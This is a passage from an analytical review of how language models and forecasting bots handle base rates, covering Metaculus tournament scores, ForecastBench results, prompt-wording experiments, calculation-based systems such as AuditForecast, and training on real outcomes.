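Storytelling may not explain the script prompt's lower accuracy, because the two prompts also differed in other ways. Under the direct prompt, the model had to find a reference class, start from its base rate, adjust for the facts of the case and list the arguments on both sides. The script prompt had none of these instructions, limited the answer to 150 words and described the experts' models as never wrong. The lower accuracy could come from losing the base-rate instructions or the space to reason. Lu could separate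 these explanations from storytelling by also asking for a direct forecast in under 150 words without those instructions.

Earlier work had found that telling stories improved a model's predictions. In mid-2023, Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on events from 2022. They had it write a scene in which characters revealed the winners of the 2022 Academy Awards. GPT-4 named the right winner in 42% to 100% of attempts for the four acting awards, but it got Best Picture wrong. It did much worse when asked directly.

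The two results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4 refused to answer direct questions about future inflation and unemployment, so a story could help simply by getting an answer. Lu's models were generally willing to give a probability when asked, so a story had less room to help. Pham and Cunningham also supplied no articles, and their direct prompts had no detailed instructions on forecasting. Their evidence is also more limited, because asking about the same award 100 times shows how consistent the model is but tests only one event.

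Pham and Cunningham also tried adding real news to a prompt. In one story, Jerome Powell, the chair of the US central bank, looked back on the year's inflation. The inflation figures he gave were lower and less accurate when the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine than when it didn't. The model had a relevant fact but apparently misjudged its effect on prices.

### Stories on the page and sayings from training

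*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the effect of reading by adding a single article to the prompt. When the article reported an invented event that contradicted a model's forecast, five recent models switched sides 74% to 82% of the time. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts about a third as often. The invented articles supported a chosen answer, while real news is often less decisive, so the difference doesn't mean that models prefer fiction. A model that can't check a report of a major event also has some reason to believe it.

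The models' average accuracy barely changed, because the invented story made them right more often when it pointed to the correct outcome and wrong more often when it didn't. The news may likewise have changed many of the answers Karkar and Chopra counted, in both directions, so their totals of 382 and 373 correct answers don't rule out a large effect.

These experiments can detect the effect of a story in the text a model is given. They are much worse at detecting the effect of a saying the model learned in training, because the training is the same in both versions and any constant effect cancels out. A story's effect may also depend on training. For example, a headline about record highs might raise a forecast only because the model has learned that momentum continues. Researchers could test the effect of the headline's wording by giving the model just the index level, 6,000, in one version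 and a headline containing the same figure in the other. If the forecasts differed, the wording would be responsible, though the difference wouldn't show where the model had learned to respond to it.

Forecasts made without any news reveal more about what a model learned in training. Before searching for anything, the models expected the Bank of Korea to keep holding its rate and *Moana* to open well. But neither forecast shows whether the model was repeating a saying or relying on a base rate that no longer applied.

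## Tournament scores: models against professionals, markets and simple historical frequencies

Tournaments measure how much forecasting errors lower a forecaster's score over hundreds of questions, which a single bad forecast about a film or an interest rate can't show. Since 2024, Metaculus has given language models and some of its best human forecasters the same questions about future events.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

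The entrants are programs, which Metaculus calls bots, that use one or more language models to turn a question, and usually some news, into a probability. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team and compares it with a team of ten Pro Forecasters, people it chose for their records on the site. It picks the bots by their scores on questions the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared questions.

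Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the professionals did better. The table gives the averages from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column translates each average into the probability the bots would give an outcome that the professionals gave 70%.

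| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead in Summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies the rough interval in the last row, so either team could be about six points better. But even the bottom of that interval is better than the bots' average in any of the first four seasons.

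The two teams can forecast differently even when their average score difference is near zero. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. We would expect this pattern if the professionals were more confident. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one forecaster says 5% while the other says 10%. The first does better nine times out of ten, by about 5 points, but worse the tenth time, by 69 points, and so scores lower on average.

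The bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on the spring's numerical questions but did worse on the other types. This seems to conflict with the epidemic tests by Merrill and colleagues, in which capable models gave some absurdly high estimates. But there were few numerical questions, and Metaculus's software rejects forecasts that put almost all their probability outside a set range, so a bot that predicted a billion trillion infections would get an error message instead of a very bad score.

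### Plain models and the systems built around them

The team of ten's results don't show how well a language model forecasts without such a system. Metaculus also runs its own simpler bots, which all use the same short prompt with different models. Each generally searches for news, makes five forecasts and combines them. One built on OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in early 2025, and one built on o3 came second in the next. In spring 2026, the best of them, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173.

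Other developers had learned to get better forecasts from the models. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel and combines forecasts from multiple runs, though Metaculus does not say that this is why it won. The blogger Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

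Most bots are also much worse than the best ten. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer into one team, the team scored −12.08, about the same as the best ten bots in 2024. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is a good rule of thumb on Metaculus, where 67% of the spring's yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A good score from one of these bots therefore can't show that the model would have started from the usual outcome without being told to.

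### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, distinguishes between questions that can be answered well using history and those that need more judgment. It releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from templates and regularly updated data. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. A forecaster can mostly answer this by knowing how rarely such records are broken.

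The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. There are few comparable cases to count, and the facts of this case matter more.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. They projected that models would catch up in about November 2026.

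It happened sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi AI's system now also ranked above them on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the results suggest parity rather than an AI lead.

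The institute thinks dataset questions may favor language models because such questions reward looking up data and establishing base rates. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that this is AI's main advantage over people. He says human forecasters often rely on judgment because counting would take too long, whereas an AI system can base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit frequencies. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so he knows such a system firsthand but also has an interest in its reputation. If he is right, the best systems rely largely on base rates rather than narrative rules of thumb. The scores are consistent with his account, but a system that got its probabilities some other way could have earned the same scores.

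### Human forecasts from 2024

Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected that the comparison was out of date. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result, but the institute itself lists the old human forecasts as a caveat. The institute responded by planning a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

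Until then, the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, because the humans and the current AI systems answered different questions. On market questions, the institute subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who misses an upset that the market also missed loses little. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores from the published data. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220.

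The adjustment would be unfair if one side had more questions on which the market is easy to beat. Dominus found that correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. That small change makes the comparison more credible as a measure of how people did in 2024, but it doesn't measure how well they would do now, with two more years of practice and AI research tools.

### Prices in the prompt

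Models may be copying market prices, which is the more important objection for a study of how they forecast. ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

The organizers published this finding themselves and added a second leaderboard to address it, where models get neither prices nor tools. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention copying or examine whether the top systems do it. The institute doesn't seem to have answered this directly, and it told Dominus that it plans to retire the second leaderboard.

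Dominus shows how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Without the price, the institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price, they typically scored 68.1, slightly below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting it unchanged.

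Without the market price, these models' score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235, which also suggests that they used base rates badly. On Metaculus, where about 70% of questions resolve "no", a forecaster could score 0.21 by answering 30% every time. If ForecastBench's market questions resolve "no" about as often, the models would have done better by giving that same answer to every question. However, the models had no news and some of them are older, so their score is weak evidence about the top systems.

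Copying the displayed price can't fully explain those systems' scores. On the index, Cassi scored 5.7 points above the price and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. But 442 of the 527 entries that Dominus tested did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

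Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the point of comparison, but much less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it already led the leaderboard on largely the same questions. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had predicted this problem, saying that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

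An agent can also find and copy a market price that it wasn't given. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. Before one meeting, the system listed two market-based sources as its "outside view". But a market price mixes the frequency of outcomes in comparable cases with whatever traders believe about the current case, including any story they have overreacted to.

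Good Judgment gives an example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung sharply toward no further rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a single example chosen by a company that sells forecasts, but it shows how a model that had never learned a bad rule of thumb could still produce a forecast based on one by relying on market prices.

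### How far frequencies go without any reasoning

Simple counting sets a useful minimum for these systems, since a language model that can't beat it adds nothing. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested a program that forecasts ForecastBench questions mostly from past frequencies. Suppose a question asks whether an economic series will be higher in 30 days. The program works as follows:

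1. It looks through the series for earlier 30-day periods, using only data from before the forecast was due. It needs at least 20.
2. It calculates how often the series rose over those periods, for example 60 times out of 100.
3. It moves that 60% partway toward 50%, which guards against reading too much into a short record.
4. It adjusts slightly for where the series stands now. If the value is unusually high by historical standards, a further rise becomes a little less likely, and the forecast might end up at 56%.
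5. It keeps the result away from 0% and 100%.

If there aren't enough past periods, the program uses a default probability stored with the question.

Over 16 rounds in 2025, this program had an average Brier score of 0.1841. The best system in the study scored 0.1839, a difference well within what chance could produce. That system was a *router*, which decides which of several programs should forecast each question. Wang let it adjust its rules after each round, using only questions that had already resolved.

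In the October 2025 round, which Wang breaks down, the router sent 1,004 of the 1,077 questions to the historical program. The two systems therefore gave the same forecast on nearly every question, which makes the tie less surprising.

That round also shows where frequencies help.

| Source of the questions | Number | Historical program's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and forecasting sites | 107 | 0.045 |
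| ACLED (conflict and protest) | 200 | 0.111 |
| Wikipedia | 192 | 0.182 |
| FRED (economic data) | 196 | 0.229 |
| DBnomics (economic data) | 190 | 0.247 |
| Yahoo Finance (share prices) | 192 | 0.251 |

On share prices, the program did no better than always forecasting 50%, and on one of the two sets of economic data it did only slightly better. Past rises and falls were of little use there because those series go up about as often as they go down. The program did far better on conflict data, where its score of 0.111 is about what a forecaster would get by knowing only that one in eight such events happens. So historical frequency is a strong guide to dataset questions when one answer is much more common than the other.

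Historical data probably contributed little to the score of 0.045 in the first row. These questions have no series of past values to count, so the program must have used its stored defaults, and the data for such questions included the market price. The program is named for its use of historical cases, but it seems to have relied on the market price for its best results.

Wang compared deterministic programs, which follow fixed formulas and always give the same output for the same input, rather than live language models. The program that scored 0.2054 imitated a team of five AI agents and a supervisor, but its "agents" were formulas that combined stored evidence. The "search" program looked only through saved material. Wang concludes that more reasoning is not always better. That may be true, but the study can't show it, or show that language models lose to base rates, because no language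 model did any reasoning in it.

These scores also cannot be compared with the superforecasters' 0.081. About 90% of the questions in Wang's October round were dataset questions, while ForecastBench weights the two question types equally and adjusts for difficulty.

Wang also reports that choosing the best program for each question after seeing the outcomes would have scored 0.1196. That figure greatly exaggerates what a better router could achieve. Suppose one program always predicts 40%, another always predicts 60%, and the events are coin tosses. Each program scores 0.26, but picking the better one afterward scores 0.16, even though nobody could have known which to pick. A more informative experiment would give a live model the same questions with and without the calculated frequency. A better score with the frequency would show that the model had not been making full use of the record.

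### What a good score can still hide

The near-tie on Metaculus limits how much the best systems can depend on bad sayings. Suppose a bot team matches the professionals except when a saying misleads it into giving the actual outcome 50% instead of 70%. Each such mistake lowers its score on that question by 34 points. If the team made one on every question, its average would be −34, far worse than in any season so far. To draw level with the professionals, it would need an equally large advantage elsewhere, which is hard to believe.

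If the mistake affected one question in ten, however, the average would fall by only 3.4 points, well inside the margin of error for Summer 2026. The summer result is consistent with such a mistake on as many as one question in five. Faster research could also offset errors of this size. Bots might misjudge one kind of question, such as turnout in a city election, and still tie overall. Detecting this would require separate scores for that kind of question, and 99 questions spread over politics, economics, sport and space are too few to provide them.

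AI systems with good overall scores still have known weaknesses. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if Democrats won an election. People at the institute expect gradual improvement but still think AI systems are worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

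Comparing bots with professionals also can't reveal an error that both make. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year. OpenAI's models solved one in September. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven between 2001 and 2025, and applying Laplace's rule of succession to that record gives a chance of about 7% a year. The forecasters' answer was close to this figure, though they may not have calculated it.

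## Prompts and calculation steps that put the base rate first

If a model may have skipped the base rate, a sentence or two in the prompt can ask for it. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by giving 100 ForecastBench questions to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, and two versions of Claude 3.5. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added or changed an instruction. The models had no news and couldn't search.

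### What the wording changed

One prompt had the model answer "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" before considering the details, then adjust the figure for the circumstances of the case. Another included the question, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The table shows the change in Brier score for these and three other prompts, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

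| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Weigh several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Update step by step with Bayes' rule | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose five answers and pick the best | +0.033 | +0.028 |

If 37 prompts had no effect, about two would still pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. After this correction, both base-rate prompts were significant in the simpler analysis (p = 0.022 and 0.036), which treats every forecast as independent even though four models answered each question. Neither prompt was significant in the main analysis, which accounts for the shared questions.

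The base-rate prompts probably help a little, although the main result looks negative. Schoenegger and colleagues report a corrected p-value of 0.77 for both prompts, but they seem to have applied the correction twice. Their test statistics imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.01 and 0.04, which become 0.13 and 0.25 when corrected once. The margin of error was about 0.011 either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 0.01.

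Some of that gain may have come from lower forecasts overall. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control prompt and about 2.5 points lower with either base-rate prompt. If 35% of the events happened, lowering every forecast by 2.5 points would improve the score by about 0.005, even without any new information about particular events.

A follow-up tested longer prompts and added two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Asking for the base rate and then for step-by-step reasoning made no difference in the main analysis. A prompt combining both base-rate wordings gained 0.004, well within the margin of error.

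The Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse even though it also told the model to start from a prior based on historical data or general knowledge. It differed in asking for a new probability after each piece of information. The models were given nothing to read, so they had to supply that information themselves. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13 for the control. The researchers suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating without being able to do it. Another possibility is that the models counted the same evidence several times.

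In the follow-up, only one prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it too made forecasts worse (+0.023). Superforecasters wrote this prompt, which had the model invent two or three related statements and give the odds of the event if each were true. Imagining that a statement is true is not evidence for it, so this step may have distorted the final forecasts.

### When pessimism passes for a base rate

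A model can appear to use base rates well because it tends to predict "no." In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2 instructions based on superforecasters' methods and compared its forecasts with those of Google employees in an internal prediction market. The instructed model did not consistently beat the employees. It tended to rate most events unlikely, which improved its score because most events in the market didn't happen.

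Pratt and colleagues therefore added a weighted score, which averages the Brier score for events that happened with the score for those that didn't. This exposes a model that predicts "no" for every event, but it also penalizes forecasts that match the base rate. If 20% of events happen, always forecasting 20% gives an ordinary Brier score of 0.16 and a weighted score of 0.34. Always forecasting 50% gives 0.25 on both, so a forecaster who knows only the base rate would get a better weighted score by ignoring it and answering 50% every time.

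Instructing a model to use base rates doesn't supply the rates themselves. In Lu and Zhang's test of a small model, the average forecast was still 39% after they stressed base rates in the prompt and filtered articles more strictly, but only 15% of the events happened. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much the wording contributed.

Developers still instruct models to start with the base rate. The agent prompts in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) both include the heading "Set the outside view first" and warn about vivid but unrepresentative stories. This is sensible advice, but the experiments on prompt wording give little reason to expect a large effect.

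### Calculating the base rate instead

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, argue that ordinary search agents collect facts, discuss them in prose and then attach a probability without showing where it came from. Their system, AuditForecast, makes the model fill in a form. It works as follows:

1. The model searches briefly to establish the current situation and the deadline.
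2. It chooses a quantitative model suited to the question, such as a formula for how far a share price usually moves in a day.
3. It looks up the inputs that the formula needs.
4. It runs code to calculate a base probability.
5. It lists facts about the case that the formula leaves out, and merges any that have the same cause.
6. It gives each remaining fact a likelihood ratio, and code multiplies the base odds by all of them.

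For example, a base probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. If one fact has a ratio of 1.5 and another has a ratio of 0.8, the final odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.30, which is a probability of 23%.

One real question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The overnight price was $296.71, and with typical daily moves of about 1.5%, the formula gave a 23.6% chance. AuditForecast then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 during the day but closed below it, and 1.12 for good earnings and a share buyback. The final forecast was 19%, and the shares closed below $300.

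Three research agents that searched more widely gave forecasts of 75%, 45% and 43%. The first wrote about "robust bullish momentum", and the other two treated $300 as a level of resistance. These are traders' rules of thumb, and AuditForecast also used one when it applied a ratio of 0.78 on the assumption that round numbers hold prices back. But this lowered its forecast by only about four points, because the model had to start from a calculated figure and express the rule as a ratio. One outcome can't show which forecast was best, but 75% is hard to defend for a share that needed to rise by about 1%.

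### Results on live questions

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, within a week of each forecast. The table gives Brier scores for GPT-5.4 as an ordinary search agent and with AuditForecast, alongside the market price at the time.

| Questions | Search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
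| Polymarket, stocks | 0.1063 | 0.0950 | 0.1265 |
| Polymarket, crypto | 0.1599 | 0.1257 | 0.1582 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.2538 | 0.2517 | 0.2540 |
| Kalshi, all | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| Kalshi, finance | 0.0588 | 0.0524 | 0.0759 |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 0.1276 | 0.0943 | 0.1073 |
| Kalshi, sports | 0.2258 | 0.2119 | 0.2263 |

AuditForecast also improved the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, although neither beat the market price on Kalshi overall. The comparison has no confidence intervals, and the 562 Polymarket questions for GPT-5.4 are not independent, because one rally can decide many questions about share prices. The ordinary agent also beat Polymarket's prices, so those prices may have been easy to beat.

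The gains were small in sports. On Polymarket, the score improved by 0.002, and the agent, AuditForecast and the market all did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. On Kalshi, it improved by about 6%, compared with 26% for entertainment. A team's win-loss record is much less useful for predicting one match than a formula based on daily price moves is for predicting whether a price will cross a threshold. So these results give little reason to expect that better arithmetic would have changed the World Cup forecasts much.

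When the researchers also removed the facts about each case and used the base probability alone, the forecasts got worse for every model on every benchmark. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0980 without the facts and 0.0938 with them (lower is better). Two specialized time-series models scored about 0.124, so the calculated base was already good and the facts improved it slightly. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a similar gain from combining a statistical forecast with a language model's, which lowered the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.169.

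### Judgments inside the formula

AuditForecast makes a forecast easy to check, but most of the numbers still come from the language model. In the Apple example, the model rated failed rallies as moderately unfavorable evidence and assigned them a factor of 0.78. Nothing in the report shows that failed rallies are 0.78 times as common before a close above $300 as before a close below it.

Cao and colleagues had another model look up the outcomes of GPT-5.4's stock forecasts and rate the likelihood ratios used in them. It rated 73% of the ratios as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. Those rated the wrong size were usually too strong. But the second model had seen the outcomes, which makes it hard to assess a likelihood ratio fairly.

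GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent in which facts it used. News of a ceasefire involving Iran helped drive a broad market rally before 22 April, but GPT-5.4 listed the ceasefire as a factor in only about half of the stock forecasts that resolved that day. It had often mentioned the ceasefire in the summary of its findings.

Overlapping facts cause a different error, because multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the facts are independent once the outcome is known. Suppose two articles report the same poll, and the poll has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Counting the poll once raises a 20% forecast to 27%, but counting it twice raises the forecast to 36%.

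AuditForecast tells the model to merge overlapping facts, and this seems to help. On events where the model merged facts, it used an average of 1.12 facts per forecast, compared with 2.62 without the instruction, and its Brier score was 0.088 instead of 0.104. But two stronger models that checked the reports still found double counting in 5.8% and 8.7% of cases, down from 12.7%.

The base probability can depend on judgment as much as the adjustments do. AuditForecast gave baseball's Seattle Mariners a 56% chance of beating the St. Louis Cardinals in April 2026. The formula it chose gives Seattle a 34% chance if the teams' actual records of 11–15 and 14–10 are used. Because the season had just begun, the model moved both records toward an even one and got a base probability of 47%. That was reasonable, but the printed calculation doesn't show how far it moved them. With a base of 34% and the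 same adjustments for the venue and the pitchers, the final forecast would have been 43%, making St. Louis the favorite.

For stock questions, the model used the same kind of formula 92% of the time, so the choice of reference class mattered less. Political questions rarely have a standard formula. When none applies, AuditForecast's instructions tell the model to estimate the base from a qualitative assessment, which is what an ordinary agent already does. The agent that forecast New York's turnout could have followed this procedure, still counted only the elections since 2001, and multiplied correctly from a bad starting point.

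### Keeping a written belief

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, lets the agent revise its probability by judgment instead of multiplying ratios. After each search, the agent updates a short record with its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system runs the agent five times on each question and averages the results.

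To isolate the effect of the record, Murphy ran the same agent with and without it on 400 ForecastBench questions. He scored the forecasts on ForecastBench's scale, the Brier Index, where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The record raised the overall score by 3.00 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval 1.95 to 4.25) and by 1.99 for Gemini 3 Flash. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the change was −0.42, with an interval that just includes zero. The record may therefore correct a weakness of the two Google models rather than a general problem with forecasting.

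Nearly all of the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from market questions, where its score rose from 78.9 to 84.2. The agent could see the market price, and submitting that price would have scored 81.5. So about half of the gain only made up for what the agent had been losing by departing from the price. With the record, its five runs differed much less from one another, perhaps because it stayed closer to the price.

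An agent that writes down its beliefs can still invent a base rate. One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent wrote that renaming attempts usually fail, with a "base rate <1%", and put the chance at 5%. It raised this to 65% after reading about the president's executive order, then settled on 28% after learning that the site used static map images. The site didn't make the change. The written record made it easy to see how little the supposed base rate had affected the forecast, but keeping that record didn't make the agent check how often past renaming attempts had failed.

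### Correcting a whole source at once

ForecastBench's dataset questions have very uneven base rates. Murphy calculated these from earlier questions:

| Type of question | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Tenfold jump in a measure of conflict | 0% |
| New vaccine for a given disease | 0% |
| Chess rating up by at least 1% | 1% |
| Any increase in a measure of conflict | 23% |
| US economic series higher | 42% |
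| Share price higher | 58% |
| Swimming record still held | 99% |

These figures scored 58.3 on the dataset questions when submitted as forecasts, and Murphy's full system scored 62.7. Adding the figures to the agent's prompt made almost no difference, which Murphy attributes to the agent finding better data itself.

He also tried correcting the forecasts afterward with Platt scaling, which uses past results to learn how far to stretch or shift a forecaster's probabilities. His version adds a separate shift for each source, which multiplies the odds of every forecast from that source by the same number. This is the right correction for a forecaster who ignores base rates. In the earlier warning-sign example, multiplying the forecaster's odds by the base-rate odds of 1 to 4 would change the forecast from 67% to the correct 33%.

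This correction should have helped considerably if the agent had been ignoring each source's base rate. Murphy found no statistically clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5 showed gains of 0.98 points with the market price in the prompt and 1.80 points without it. The Gemini result is good evidence that the agent wasn't generally ignoring how often such events happen, but it doesn't rule out errors that vary from question to question, such as trusting one dramatic headline.

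A plain model without search or tools did much worse with the same information. It scored 59.8 on dataset questions without the base rates and 51.9 with them, although copying the base rates would have scored 58.3. Correcting each source raised the 51.9 to 56.9. The model seems to have misused the base rates it was given, but these figures come from a superseded version of the paper, and the prompt may have presented the base rates confusingly.

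### Neglect or poor arithmetic?

The research agent that gave Apple a 45% chance did consider frequencies. It assumed that the share's daily moves had a standard deviation of about 1% and estimated a 30–40% chance of the required 0.7% rise. The correct figure is about 24%. The agent then decided that the baseline "might be near 0.5". Only this second mistake, abandoning its own estimate, resembles base-rate neglect. AuditForecast prevents both mistakes by running code and requiring the model to use the result.

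Cao and colleagues found stronger signs of base-rate neglect when they asked GPT-5.4 to list evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights in any way. It almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted from there. On Kalshi questions, this method scored 0.160, compared with 0.146 for AuditForecast. A forecaster who ignores the base rate completely also starts from 50%, although GPT-5.4 could still have included a historical frequency as one of the weighted items.

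Another of their tests kept the calculated base and the list of facts but let the model choose the final probability in prose. This scored 0.0815, worse than the 0.0764 achieved when code did the multiplication. If models tended to discard a base rate after reading a story, we would expect a larger gap. But the test covered only 37 events, too few to settle the question.

Murphy found that a more explicit Bayesian method, in which the model estimated likelihoods for the evidence, was less accurate than revising the probability by judgment. Schoenegger and colleagues' Bayesian prompt also made forecasts worse. Together, these results suggest that AuditForecast's advantage more likely comes from its calculated starting point and small number of adjustments than from multiplication. Murphy's system uses calculation where it can. For one dataset with many temperature questions, it bypasses the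 language model and submits a statistical estimate, because the model handled seasonal patterns badly.

The gains are therefore stronger evidence that calculation beats unaided judgment than that models had been neglecting base rates. AuditForecast can't separate the two explanations, because it changes what the agent searches for, how it gets its starting figure and how it combines the evidence. It also always gives the base rate full weight, so we can't tell from its forecasts how much weight the model would have chosen.

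Models respond to a probability they are shown. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, showing a model an outside probability raised the correlation between that probability and the model's forecast from 0.60 to 0.84, and improved the model's Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098. But it roughly halved the benefit of combining the two forecasts, from 0.0015 to 0.0007, because the model's forecast contained less independent information. A developer who plans to combine a model's forecast with a separately calculated base rate may do better to ask for the forecast before showing the model the base rate.

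## Training models on real outcomes

Prompts and formulas change how a model uses what it has already learned, whereas training on outcomes changes the model itself. The model gives a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and the forecast's score becomes a reward. Training then makes well-rewarded answers more likely, a method known as *reinforcement learning*. For yes-or-no questions, the usual reward is the Brier score with a minus sign:

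reward = −(forecast − outcome)²

Suppose events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time. A model that answers 30% scores −0.49 when the event happens and −0.09 when it doesn't, for an average of −0.21. A model that answers 60%, perhaps because a saying makes the event sound likely, scores −0.16 and −0.36 in those cases, for an average of −0.30. Answering 30% gives the best average, so training pushes the model toward the true frequency without anyone supplying that frequency.

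The model usually answers each question several times, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, the model answers 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, and the event doesn't happen. If the reward is the negative squared error, the average is −0.245, and training favors the 20% answer most. Training favors the correct answer only over many such questions, because the events that do happen count against forecasts that are too low.

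### Which sayings the reward weakens

Training on real outcomes should make a model rely less on sayings that are usually false, such as "2-0 is a dangerous lead". If teams leading 2-0 at half-time win 90% of the time, a model that follows the saying and predicts 70% will have a Brier score that is worse by an average of 0.04 per match than a model that predicts 90%.

But the reward also reinforces a saying that usually holds, and does little to teach the model its exceptions. Suppose that in one match out of 100, the referee has sent off two of the leading side's players, and these teams win only half the time. A model that recognizes such matches and says 50% earns, on average, only about 0.0016 more reward per match than a model that gives every match the same forecast. That is about a twenty-fifth of the gain from dropping the false saying. A set of 1,000 matches would include only about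 ten of these exceptions, and the model couldn't learn from them if the match descriptions didn't mention that the players had been sent off.

### Ten thousand questions from Polymarket

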